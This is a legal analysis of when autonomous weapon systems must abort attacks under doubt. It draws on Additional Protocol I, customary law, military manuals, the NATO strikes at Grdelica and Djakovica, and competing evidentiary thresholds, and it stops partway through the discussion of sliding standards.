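# When an Autonomous System Should Abort Under Doubt: Lessons from the Law of Precautions in Attack

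## Background: lawful targets, autonomous weapons and two kinds of error

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Suppose an army sends one to search a stretch of road behind the front for enemy supply trucks. The enemy is short of military trucks, so its soldiers also drive utility trucks taken from farms and building firms, and the weapon's stored description of a target covers those too. After twenty minutes, the weapon's sensors detect a truck of the right size and shape. It may be carrying ammunition, or a family fleeing the fighting with their furniture.

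The case adapts an example from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and works to protect victims of war. The ICRC warns that a weapon meant to strike repurposed utility trucks runs a high risk of hitting similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

An army may destroy a truck that holds ammunition, but not one that holds only a family. Soldiers have long faced such choices, and the law gives them some guidance. They must call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful, and they must treat people as civilians when in doubt about their status. It is harder to say whether a rule written for officers can also determine when a machine should stop, because an engineer has to turn "doubt" into something a machine can measure.

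### The law and whom it binds

International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a conflict may fight, regardless of who started it. Its principle of distinction requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An "attack" is any act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence.

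The fullest written version of these rules is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and applies to international armed conflicts. Article 48 contains the basic rule of distinction. Articles 50 and 52 define civilians and civilian objects. They also contain the doubt rule, under which a person, or an object normally used for civilian purposes, is presumed to be civilian in case of doubt. Article 57 lists the precautions an attacker must take, including the duty to cancel or suspend an attack.

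The Protocol binds only the states that have joined it. More than 170 have, including Russia, Ukraine, China, Britain and France. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey have not joined either. States outside the Protocol must still follow customary law, the rules that states generally follow in the belief that the law obliges them to. The ICRC counts distinction, the verification of targets and the duty to cancel or suspend an attack among these rules, so for an American or Israeli commander the duty to stop rests on custom. It is more contested whether customary law also includes the doubt rule in the form the Protocol gives it.

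### What makes a target lawful

An object is a military objective if, in the circumstances at the time, it both makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. All other objects are civilian.

The four words in the first condition (nature, location, use and purpose) matter a good deal for machines. Tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars are military by nature, however they are being used. A hill can become a military objective by its location, a hotel by its use if troops are sleeping in it, and a bridge by its purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it. "Purpose" means intended future use, so an attacker has to work out what the enemy means to do.

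The truck on the road can be a military objective only by use. According to the ICRC, a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it does that work. The truck could therefore stop being a lawful target within hours, without any change that an overhead camera would detect. By comparison, a merchant ship is much less likely to set off a weapon that looks for the sonar signature, shape and heading of a particular enemy submarine. For this reason, the ICRC has proposed that a new treaty limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. Existing law contains no such general limit.

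People raise the same problem in a sharper form. An army may attack enemy combatants, but not those who are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight because they have surrendered, fallen captive or become too badly hurt to defend themselves. Civilians are immune unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and then only for such time as they do. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who means to sell them keeps the protection; one who means to help the other side loses it. A camera would record the same theft in both cases. (Strictly, the term "military objective" covers objects only, but as shorthand it can take in a person whom an army may lawfully attack.)

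An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. If the ammunition truck has stopped beside a crowded clinic, the attacker must also consider whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. This is the rule of proportionality, and it can forbid a strike even when nobody doubts what the truck is.

### What an autonomous weapon is

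The definition in the first sentence above follows that of the United States Department of Defense, and the ICRC's is nearly the same. A June 2026 draft from the chair of the United Nations expert group on these weapons adds a verb, so that the system must "identify, select, and engage" a target. Two other terms are central to this report. Activation is the point after which the weapon can find and strike something without further human action. The target profile is the stored description that the system matches against what it senses. It might be a shape, an infrared or radar signature, or a speed and heading.

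The person who activates such a weapon chooses a kind of target, a place and a period of time, but not a particular truck. Lawyers disagree about what to call this. Sari (2026), an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that there is no authoritative account of what "selecting" a target involves. It might mean only the machine's act of finding a match, or it might also include the operator's earlier choice of what to look for. Sari thinks it is more useful to ask how the operator and the system divide the work between them. That seems right, at least for the truck. The operator decided that trucks of this shape were worth attacking and the weapon found one, but neither step established what was in the back.

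The definition does not require artificial intelligence. A landmine qualifies because the victim's weight or presence triggers it and nobody chooses the victim. Anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radio signals, also qualify. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* treats this breadth as a reason to be suspicious of arguments that all autonomous weapons are novel and unpredictable. Drones that steer themselves, or that lock on to a target a pilot has already picked, do not qualify. They automate navigation or the last seconds of flight, but a person still chooses the target.

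Decision-support software also falls outside the definition. The Pentagon's Project Maven applies computer vision to drone video and satellite images and marks objects for analysts to look at. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references data such as a telephone number and a street address before it flags a possible target. Such tools can greatly influence an attack, and Sari accepts that in some cases the operator may do little more than confirm what the software proposes. But a person still makes at least one decision between the software's output and any use of force, whereas in an autonomous weapon the match itself triggers the strike.

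### How armies have used them

The best-known example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the United States Navy brought into service in 1980 and that more than twenty other states have since adopted. It searches for and detects threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and assesses whether it has destroyed them, all without operator input during the engagement. Active protection systems similarly defend armoured vehicles by intercepting rockets and missiles in the last moments of flight. Some loitering munitions, such as the Israeli Harpy, patrol an area and dive on enemy radars.

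The problem of the truck hardly arises in most of these uses, because targets such as anti-ship missiles carry no civilians. Armies have also mostly kept such weapons to places where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out. The ICRC notes that many are fixed in position, and that human operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception. Armies laid them with far fewer restraints, and the results led most states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

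These habits are now loosening. The ICRC points to swarms, AI in targeting, and weapons built for attack rather than defence. Sari expects autonomous targeting to spread to more kinds of targets and places. The first public cases come from the war in Ukraine, though the evidence for them is uneven.

One is a test that a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry described in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). According to this account, a manufacturer sent out drones about two years earlier that were set to destroy anything in a given area. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which relays the same story, places the test near Bakhmut and reports that ten quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers. All of this information comes from the manufacturer's side, and the test was a one-off. A drone ordered to destroy whatever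 it meets hardly has a target profile, so it has no basis for sparing anything.

The second case is better documented. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported for The New York Times that a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Russian operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station and then choose its own point of impact, most likely the propane tanks. Ukrainian investigators inferred this from the wreckage of several such drones, which carried cameras and cheap Nvidia minicomputers but no antennas, and from unencrypted code that showed what the drones had learned to recognise. Nvidia confirmed the make of the computer from the newspaper's photographs. Meduza's summary of the reporting, *NYT* (2026), makes clear that those photographs showed two other drones, not the one that killed the civilians.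 In earlier models on both sides, AI had handled only the "last mile", after a pilot had picked the target.

The immediate cause of these deaths was probably bad navigation, since the drone hit a wall on its way to the station. They do not look like a case of a machine mistaking civilians for soldiers. If the Ukrainians have read the code correctly, the target profile described propane tanks at petrol stations. These are ordinarily civilian objects, though a station that fuels an army can become a military one. A rule about doubt does little good when operators have programmed a weapon to look for the wrong thing.

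Ukraine is also running trials in Crimea of systems that select their own targets, according to the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, cited by Meduza. No deaths have been reported so far. In the United States, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans to unite the military's scattered drone programmes under a single headquarters, which would begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command would cover unmanned systems in general, many of which need never choose a target, but the plans give some idea of the scale of the Pentagon's planning.

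### Strike or stop

In the truck example, the weapon can strike or abort, and the truck may be carrying ammunition or a family, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The truck holds ammunition | The truck holds a family |
|---|---|---|
| **The weapon strikes** | Lawful engagement | Wrongful engagement |
| **The weapon stops** | False abort | Correct abort |

A wrongful engagement is a strike on a person or object that was protected. A false abort is the opposite mistake, stopping an attack that would have been lawful. (The table leaves proportionality aside. If the ammunition truck is standing next to the crowded clinic, stopping may well be correct.)

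With the same sensors and profile, a stricter test for striking reduces wrongful engagements but increases false aborts. Suppose the weapon finds a hundred matching trucks in a week, eighty carrying military supplies and twenty carrying civilians. Striking every match would result in twenty wrongful engagements and no false aborts, while striking none would result in eighty false aborts and no wrongful engagements. Only better information about what the trucks contain can reduce both errors at once.

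A wrongful engagement is also easier to notice than a false abort. It leaves a burnt truck and bodies, and sometimes leads to an investigation. After a false abort, the truck drives on, and the army may never find out what was in it.

"Wrongful" describes the result of an engagement and leaves open who, if anyone, broke the law. Commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time, a principle that goes back to the trial of German generals after the Second World War. A pilot who took every feasible precaution and still hit the family has made a wrongful engagement but has not necessarily broken the law. An officer who fires blindly and happens to hit ammunition may still have broken the rules on precautions.

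How much wrongful engagement the law tolerates from an autonomous weapon is disputed. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* considers an anti-tank weapon used in an area where heavy construction vehicles are also operating. Some of those vehicles may match the weapon's target profile, and it may hit them. The article argues that using the weapon could still be lawful, because the tanks may be critical targets, no more discriminating weapon may be available, and the risk to civilians may not outweigh the military gain. The ICRC considers a closely similar case, a weapon that targets troop carriers where the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it, and calls its use an indiscriminate attack, which the law prohibits outright.

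The two positions differ on how to classify the harm from a mistaken strike. The first weighs it under proportionality, together with the harm an attacker expects to cause to bystanders near a lawful target. But the construction vehicle is not a bystander, because the weapon selected it and fired at it. This favours the ICRC's reading wherever civilian look-alikes are known to be present. One difficulty with that reading is that human gunners also mistake one vehicle for another, and the law requires them to take feasible precautions, not to be perfect. The choice between the two views matters to an engineer who has to decide when the system should abort. Under the first, a large enough military advantage can outweigh a wrongful engagement, while under the ICRC's reading, a foreseeable series of wrongful engagements rules out the mission before launch.

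"Stopping" can mean several things. Cancelling the attack on the truck means calling it off for good, while suspending it means holding off until more is known, for instance until the truck turns towards a depot or a refugee camp. "Abort" covers both. Abstention, a term from machine learning, means that a model gives no output for a case, so the software labels the truck neither military nor civilian. Deferral means passing the case to a person or another system for decision. This requires a recipient that the system can reach, so a drone without an antenna, like those in Zaporizhzhia, can abort an attack but cannot defer the decision.

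## The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Suppose the weapon has found its truck and begun its dive when its cameras show two children sitting on a mattress in the back. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I governs this situation. Under it, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the attack may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

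### What must stop, and when

The duty applies both to strikes still being planned and to those under way, but the weapon determines how late an attacker can cancel. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, points out that nobody can call back a shell once the gun has fired, so the attacker's last chance to stop comes just before launch. Weapons that fly for minutes or hours allow more time. Sari describes how the Israeli Harpy, according to its manufacturer, breaks off its attack if the enemy radar stops transmitting. The Harpy therefore aborts without human help, but only because it has lost its target, which is still a military objective after its crew switches it off.

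The word "becomes" implies that something has changed since the planning stage. A 1973 commentary on the draft treaty gave two reasons for treating those who launch an attack separately from those who plan it: earlier observations might prove partly wrong, and the situation might have changed profoundly since.

"Apparent" is harder to interpret because the text leaves open to whom the fact must be apparent. It makes more sense to count whatever is evident from the information reasonably available to the people running the attack than to count only what they actually noticed. Under the narrower reading, a commander could escape the duty by not looking, even though other parts of Article 57 oblige the people running the attack to collect that information.

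The children on the mattress set off the first of the three triggers. The second is needed because some objects are off limits even when they are military objectives. Article 56, for example, forbids attacks on a dam of military value if the released water could cause severe losses among civilians. The third applies if the ammunition truck pulls up beside the crowded clinic. It allows for some uncertainty, since nobody has to know that the blast will kill patients, only that excessive harm "may be expected". The first trigger instead requires a fact about the target to become apparent.

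### Treaty and custom

States outside the Protocol are bound only by the customary version of the duty, Rule 19 in the ICRC's study. According to Henckaerts's *Study on customary international humanitarian law*, the rule requires each party to "do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack" once the relevant facts become apparent. Unlike the Protocol, Rule 19 does not list special protection as a separate trigger, and it also applies in civil wars.

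The main difference is that under the treaty an attack "shall be cancelled", while under Rule 19 a party must do "everything feasible" to cancel it. In most cases this hardly matters, and the ICRC cites the two provisions together as a duty to do everything feasible. It could matter for a weapon that nobody can recall. An army that launches a drone without an antenna might argue under Rule 19 that no step was feasible after launch. That argument would be harder to make under the treaty's wording, because the attack should have stopped and did not.

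The ICRC would reject the army's argument for a different reason. In its view, using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse an attacker from taking precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. The rules may therefore require the army to choose a weapon that allows a person to intervene. This seems right, because otherwise an army could reduce its legal duties by buying cheaper drones.

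### Where doubt comes in

Now suppose the cameras show only a tarpaulin with something bulky underneath. It has not become apparent that the truck is civilian, but it isn't clearly military either. Article 57(2)(b), read alone, lets the strike go ahead, because it requires the attacker to cancel or suspend if it becomes apparent that the truck is not a military objective, not if there is merely doubt.

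Doubt matters under two other rules. The first is the duty to verify in Article 57(2)(a)(i). Anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into four steps: gathering information, judging its reliability, applying the legal definition, and confirming that the target about to be hit is the one that was checked.

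The last step follows because the duty attaches to a particular target. An officer may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives and still not know whether the shape on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. The trial chamber took the same approach in *Strugar*, a case about the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik. It looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none, and it did not accept the assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls as enough.

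Nor does the duty end when a target goes on an approved list. Sari cites the British military manual, which requires commanders to keep reviewing such lists and gives the example of a headquarters that loses its military character once the unit has moved elsewhere. Norway's manual requires soldiers to identify a person again if they lose sight of them. The ICRC wants attackers to collect and analyse information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack itself, and adds that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient on their own. For an autonomous weapon, Sari concludes that the operator cannot discharge the whole duty at activation, because at that point nobody knows which truck the weapon will find. (Whether a machine may do the remaining checks is disputed.)

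The second rule is the doubt rule, with its presumption of civilian status. Combined with the duty to verify, it yields an argument for stopping:

1. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify that this particular truck is a military objective, and must keep doing so until the strike.
2. Sometimes doubt remains even after the attacker has done everything feasible.
3. While its use is in doubt, an object normally used for civilian purposes counts as civilian.
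4. Nobody may direct an attack at a civilian object.
5. So, while the doubt lasts, the attacker may not strike, and must cancel or suspend an attack that has already begun.

The third premise covers a farm truck but not a vehicle of a type that only armies use. For objects of doubtful status in general, the ICRC asks whether there are sufficient indicators to warrant an attack, a looser test than a presumption. States also disagree about how much doubt triggers the rule and whether it is part of customary law at all.

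But the second half of the last step is the weakest part of the argument. A presumption settles how the attacker must treat the truck, but doesn't make it *apparent* that the truck is civilian. The drafters wrote "in case of doubt" in Articles 50 and 52 and "becomes apparent" in Article 57, and a lawyer for the attacker would argue that they meant different things. On this view, the crew may not launch if they are in doubt, but once the missile is in the air, they must divert it only if they know the truck is civilian. Sari's account lends this some support, because it says the duty to verify lasts only until "the actual commencement of the engagement".

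A good reply is that the conclusion does not depend on Article 57(2)(b). The ban on attacking civilian objects still applies after launch, and a crew that keeps a laser on a truck it must presume to be civilian is still attacking that truck. There would also be little point in collecting information during an attack, as the ICRC requires, if new doubts had no consequences. The reply is persuasive where the attacker can still stop, but it relies on reading the provisions together, since none expressly requires an attacker to abort a strike in flight because of doubt.

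The two readings imply different defaults for an autonomous weapon. A weapon built around Article 57(2)(b) alone would strike unless it detected signs of civilians, so it would hit the truck with the tarpaulin. A weapon built around the combined argument would strike only while it had adequate grounds for treating the truck as military, so it would break off the attack.

### Effort, not success

The law does not require attackers to be right about their targets, and its drafters considered and rejected a stricter rule. A 1958 ICRC draft would have required attackers to make sure that their targets were duly identified as military. At a 1971 conference, government experts objected that commanders often lack the information to be certain. In 1973 the ICRC offered one version in which planners "shall ensure" that targets are duly identified and another in which they take all reasonable steps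 to ensure it.

According to Sari, Britain supported the second version at the diplomatic conference that adopted the Protocol, because "shall ensure" implied an absolute obligation that no army could realistically meet. Belgium drew on the civil law distinction between an obligation to use certain means and an obligation to achieve a result, and argued that precautions are the first kind. The conference settled on "everything feasible".

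"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including both humanitarian and military considerations. A commander may consider the danger to troops sent for a closer look, competing demands on reconnaissance aircraft, and which weapons are available. What is feasible therefore depends on the equipment. If an unmanned aircraft can make a second pass without risking a pilot, its operator has less excuse for not making one.

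This history concerns the duty to verify. Article 57(2)(b) kept its categorical wording, and the condition attached to it keeps it from demanding perfection. An attacker does not breach it by missing a fact that never became apparent, and presumably no one can be obliged to recall a shell in flight. But once the attacker sees the children and can still turn the weapon away, the treaty's text does not allow inconvenience as an excuse for failing to do so.

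### Whom the duty binds

The duty to verify binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Several delegations worried that this would burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. Switzerland said at the conference that the obligations could concern only the high command. It later entered a reservation to Article 57(2), which it withdrew in 2005. Most delegations wanted a single provision that also covered close combat, where a junior commander may have to decide the fate of civilians. The British manual now extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. Their responsibility depends on whether they have any discretion over how to carry out the attack.

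Article 57(2)(b) is in the passive voice and does not specify who must act, so it is natural to apply the duty to anyone who learns the relevant fact and has the power to stop the attack. Jensen discusses an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot cannot see the target through bad weather and has to rely on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system. The pilot can verify very little, but if the cloud parts and shows a school bus, the pilot cannot excuse the attack by saying that someone else chose the target. Similarly, under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, only those who plan or decide on an attack have a duty to verify the target, but others must still take appropriate steps if they learn that it is protected.

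### The bridge at Grdelica

On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an aircraft launched two guided bombs at a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. Both hit a passenger train, and at least ten people died. A committee set up by the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court, examined whether to investigate this and other incidents and reported its findings in the *Final Report to the Prosecutor* in June 2000.

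The committee accepted that the bridge was a military objective. NATO had described it as part of a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. The doubt rule therefore did not protect the passengers, because it concerns a target's status, not the amount of harm around it. The relevant trigger was the third, excessive civilian harm.

General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said that the pilot launched the first bomb from many miles away while watching the aim point on a five-inch screen, and that the train came into view with less than a second to go, too late to divert the bomb. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who wrote a technical study of the strike, disputed the timing. A German newspaper later reported that NATO had shown the cockpit video at three times its real speed. The committee found that, even on Wenz's figures, whoever was guiding the bomb probably had less than seven or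 eight seconds to react, while flying in a combat zone.

The realistic opportunity to stop the first bomb came before launch. Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) argues that the attacking aircraft, or another one, could have flown over the area to check for trains and then waited for this train to cross. An extra pass might have exposed a crew to air defences, which affects whether it was feasible. But the bridge could not move, so a short delay would probably have put NATO at little disadvantage.

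The second bomb is much harder to defend. The aircraft circled back after its crew knew that they had hit a train. Clark explained that the pilot still believed the mission was to destroy the bridge, and so aimed at the opposite end from where the train had come. Smoke and cloud then hid the bridge, the train had slid forward, and the bomb struck it again. Wenz put the bridge's length at about 50 metres, which is usually shorter than five railway carriages, so aiming at the far end offered little safety. No bomb was in flight when the crew chose to attack again, so they could have waited for the smoke to clear or returned to base.

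The ICTY committee recommended against investigating either bomb. It found too little basis to investigate the first. Its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in releasing the second, but agreed that the incident did not meet the criteria for an investigation.

This falls well short of a finding that the crew had complied with Article 57. The committee was looking for crimes, and the crime of unlawful attack requires intention or recklessness, so a merely careless failure to stop would not qualify. Its list of a commander's duties includes verifying targets, choosing suitable weapons and refraining from disproportionate attacks, but omits the duty to cancel or suspend, and the committee never applies that duty to the bridge. The committee also worked entirely from documents, and CBS News (2000) reported that it had not interviewed the people who directed or carried out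 the bombing.

Amnesty International did apply the duty and concluded that the second attack appeared to violate Article 57 unless destroying the bridge at that moment was important enough to justify the likely deaths, an argument NATO had not made. On the known facts, that is the more convincing answer to whether the crew should have stopped. The train's presence had become apparent, but its position under the smoke was uncertain, and the crew attacked without finding out where it was.

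### The convoy at Djakovica

Two days later, NATO did suspend an attack while its aircraft were in the air, though only after bombs had killed civilians. Crews flying at about 15,000 feet were looking for Serb forces they believed were burning villages near Djakovica in Kosovo. NATO also had reports that these forces were using civilian vehicles, much like the soldiers in the truck example. According to the ICTY committee's reconstruction, the first bomb fell at about 11:10, on a line of dark green vehicles. A third aircraft then found a much larger convoy. At 12:16 NATO verified it as a Yugoslav army convoy, and bombed it three minutes later.

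At about 12:40, someone questioned the target, saying that Serb forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size. The assessment from the scene was that military and civilian vehicles were mixed. At around 13:00, an order suspended attacks until the target could be verified. Some 70 to 75 civilians died in the incident as a whole. NATO later admitted that the vehicles looked like tractors on the cockpit video, but maintained that they had looked military to the naked eye.

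The ICTY committee credited NATO with suspending the attack as soon as it suspected that civilians were present, and again recommended no investigation. That credit seems generous, because the committee's own timeline shows that about twenty minutes passed between the doubt and the order to suspend, and that one F-16 dropped three bombs between 12:35 and 12:45.

Even so, the order went further than Article 57(2)(b) requires on its own. Nobody had established that the convoy was civilian, but commanders stopped because they were unsure and required verification before any further attack, in line with the combined argument. Human Rights Watch, whose comments the committee quotes, reported that General Michael Short, who commanded the air operation, also told crews not to attack military vehicles mixed with civilian ones. That instruction spared crews from judging each mixed convoy from 15,000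 feet, but it let some lawful targets go.

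## How much doubt forbids an attack

The NATO commanders at Djakovica suspended the attacks because they had reason to doubt their target. Additional Protocol I offers little guidance on how much doubt should stop an attack, because its doubt rule applies simply "in case of doubt". Attackers rarely have no doubt at all, so it matters a great deal how much the law tolerates.

A standard example is a man digging beside a road. Suppose a drone's infrared camera detects him at two in the morning. He may be burying a bomb, or he may be a farmer clearing a ditch while the air is cool.

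### What the two articles leave out

Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". This presumption applies to anyone, but it covers only doubt about civilian status. The man beside the road may be a civilian even if he is burying a bomb, since a farmer who occasionally helps the local insurgents need not belong to any armed group. The doubt in his case is about whether he is taking a direct part in hostilities, which the article does not mention. The ICRC's 2009 *Interpretive Guidance* on direct participation extends the presumption to doubt about a civilian's conduct, but it does not bind states.

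Article 52(3) is narrower, covering objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as places of worship, houses and schools. If there is doubt about whether the enemy is using such an object in a way that effectively helps its military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. In *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, Nasu and Watts (2023), who teach law at the US Military Academy at West Point, point out that this wording covers doubt about an object's use but not about its location or purpose, so it does not protect a hotel that enemy troops may be planning to occupy. They also exclude means of transport, which they say are not ordinarily devoted solely to civilian purposes.

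On that reading, even the farm truck with the tarpaulin might fall outside the article. That seems too narrow, since the truck normally does only farm work. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, go further and consider it self-evident that doubt can also bar attacks on objects the article doesn't list, especially those that would be lawful targets only because of their use or purpose. They also point to the second half of the definition of a military objective. An attacker may know that some enemy troops will cross a remote bridge and still doubt that destroying it would bring any definite advantage. Article 52(3) does not cover that doubt.

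Neither article specifies how strong the doubt must be, and the negotiating records don't settle it. Belgium and Britain proposed that the presumption for persons should hold until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that someone was about to commit a hostile act, but the conference rejected this. It also debated but did not adopt an exception to Article 52(3) for objects in contact zones, where opposing forces meet. Supporters had argued that soldiers would not respect a presumption that put them in danger. Because this exception was not adopted, it is harder to read a general exception for military need into the article.

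### Standards in manuals and courts

The strictest wording comes from the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, under which even "slight doubt" obliges those planning an attack to seek more information. This passage concerns the duty to verify, so it requires further reconnaissance but does not ban every attack where slight doubt exists. It also does not settle what a commander may do if a little doubt remains after a second look. Under the same commentary on Article 50, attackers should treat people of doubtful status as civilians until further information is available, but there is again no measure of how much doubt is required.

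Britain allows attacks under much more doubt. When it ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only when "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information available from all sources. It also declared that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the safety of troops or to preserve the military situation. France entered a similar reservation.

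Read narrowly, the second part of the British declaration lets a patrol under fire from a farmhouse shoot back before it has worked out who is inside. Read broadly, it leaves little of the rule standing, because most attacks serve to preserve somebody's military situation. Schmitt and Schauss take the caveats to mean that military factors help to determine whether a doubt counts as substantial. The narrow reading fits better with the conference's decision not to exempt contact zones, though states make declarations of this kind precisely because they want more room than the text gives them. (How much danger soldiers should accept in order to spare civilians is a separate ethical question.)

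Other states fall between these positions. Norway's standard is "more likely than not", although Nasu and Watts cite its manual as also weighing the doubt against the consequences of not attacking. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan used the same phrase to define "positive identification" of a target, and Israel used it to describe its practice in Gaza in 2014. Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* argues that this standard can require anything from clear and convincing evidence to something close to proof beyond reasonable doubt, depending on the facts.

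*On Target?* (2007), a comment in the Yale Law Journal, explains that the Israeli Supreme Court's 2006 judgment on targeted killings treated terrorists as civilians whom the army may attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The court required the army to have well-based information before deciding that someone was taking a direct part. In *Galić* (2003), a case about the siege of Sarajevo, an ICTY trial chamber instead held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe, in the attacker's circumstances and on the information available, that the person is a combatant.

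These standards can't simply be ranked from strict to lax, because they measure different things. "Slight" and "substantial" describe the doubt that remains. "More likely than not" compares two explanations of what the attacker sees. The Israeli demand concerns the quality of the information, and an army can have excellent sources that leave the matter evenly balanced or one poor source that points firmly in one direction. A group of experts who restated the law of air and missile warfare chose another test, under which doubt bars an attack if it would make a reasonable attacker hold back. This is hard to disagree with, but it doesn't tell an attacker how much doubt that is.

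### The American change of position

The United States long rejected the doubt rule. Until 2023, the Defense Department's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. It barred attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations", but otherwise left commanders free to act on the information they had. The Department argued that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and would reward enemies who hid among civilians. Just Security's *Clear Error in the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* argued that the denial rested on basic legal errors.

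On 31 July 2023 the department reversed its position. The revised manual, as the U.S. Department of Defense described it, recognises a legal duty to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This duty goes further than the Protocol in some respects. It covers conduct as well as status, so an American operator may not fire on the man beside the road unless the information, assessed in good faith, indicates that he is taking a direct part in hostilities. It also applies from the outset, whereas the Protocol's rule applies only once there is doubt. Nasu and Watts object that soldiers must now treat everyone and everything around them as civilian until something shows otherwise, which even the Protocol's parties never agreed to do.

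The revision did much less to settle how much information is enough. The manual permits attacks despite some doubt and sets no fixed standard of proof. Commanders need "an honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective, and their professional judgment must be reasonable in the circumstances. Voss (2023) concludes in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War* that the evidence needed for an attack is probably the same under the old and new texts, though starting from a presumption may affect how people weigh that evidence. In *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, a military lawyer complained about having to tell commanders to presume that a doubtful target is civilian without being able to say how much certainty would overcome the presumption.

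A requirement of honest belief is hard to apply to a weapon that selects its own targets, because software has no beliefs. Boothby (2023), in *A Commentary on the Amendments*, suggests provisionally that for systems reacting at digital speed, the duty of good faith would fall on the people who procure, test, install, activate and monitor them. That is a sensible way to keep someone responsible, but most of these people would have to form their belief before anyone had seen the target. They could honestly believe that the system was reliable without having any belief about the man beside the road.

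The 2023 wording appears to be still in force. A Lawfare article quoted the passage on houses and schools as current in 2026, and there is no sign of a later revision. But *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Because the standard depends so heavily on judgment, such changes could weaken it in practice even if its wording stays the same.

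### A fixed threshold or a sliding one

The case for a fixed threshold starts with the military lawyer's complaint. Soldiers have to learn a rule before they need it, and lawyers have to be able to explain it. If the required certainty changes with every target, neither can say in advance what the law demands, and a commander who wants to attack can usually find some reason why this target is special. A second argument is that the treaty's drafters expressly weighed civilian harm against military advantage in the rule of proportionality, but wrote no such test into the articles on doubt, which don't mention military advantage at all.

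In *Deontological Distinction in War*, Ferzan (2019) proposes such a threshold, preponderance of the evidence, which requires the evidence that someone is a lawful target to outweigh the evidence against. Ferzan prefers a test based on evidence to one based on soldiers' beliefs, partly because relying on beliefs creates practical problems.

Schmitt (2023), in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack*, argues by contrast that a single threshold oversimplifies how armies make decisions. Part of this view is hard to dispute, because a headquarters that has watched a house for three weeks can learn far more than a soldier with three seconds to react, and must already do more under the duty to take feasible precautions. Just Security argues on this basis that the standard rises with what an attacker can find out, and that the law itself can require something close to certainty for a planned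 strike far from any battlefield.

Lowering the standard because the target is important is much more controversial. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance* is often cited in support of a flexible standard. Its factors for attackers to consider are the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake could do to their own forces or to protected people, but not the target's military value. The American manual adds this factor as "the military advantage expected from the attack". Three well-known proposals for a flexible standard also differ on whether it should count.

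Corn (2012), in *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, borrows from American police law. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires searches to be reasonable, and courts demand more information for more serious intrusions because mistakes in them do more damage. Corn reasons that targeting decisions must also be reasonable, and that how much a commander needs to know should likewise depend on the consequences of a mistake. In Schmitt and Schauss's summary, an attack on enemy soldiers or their equipment requires only reasonable suspicion, the standard for a brief police stop. An attack on objects normally used for civilian purposes requires probable cause, the standard for an arrest. The standard rises to a preponderance of the evidence for civilians suspected of taking a direct part in hostilities, and to something like clear and convincing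 proof for unconventional targets outside areas of active hostilities.

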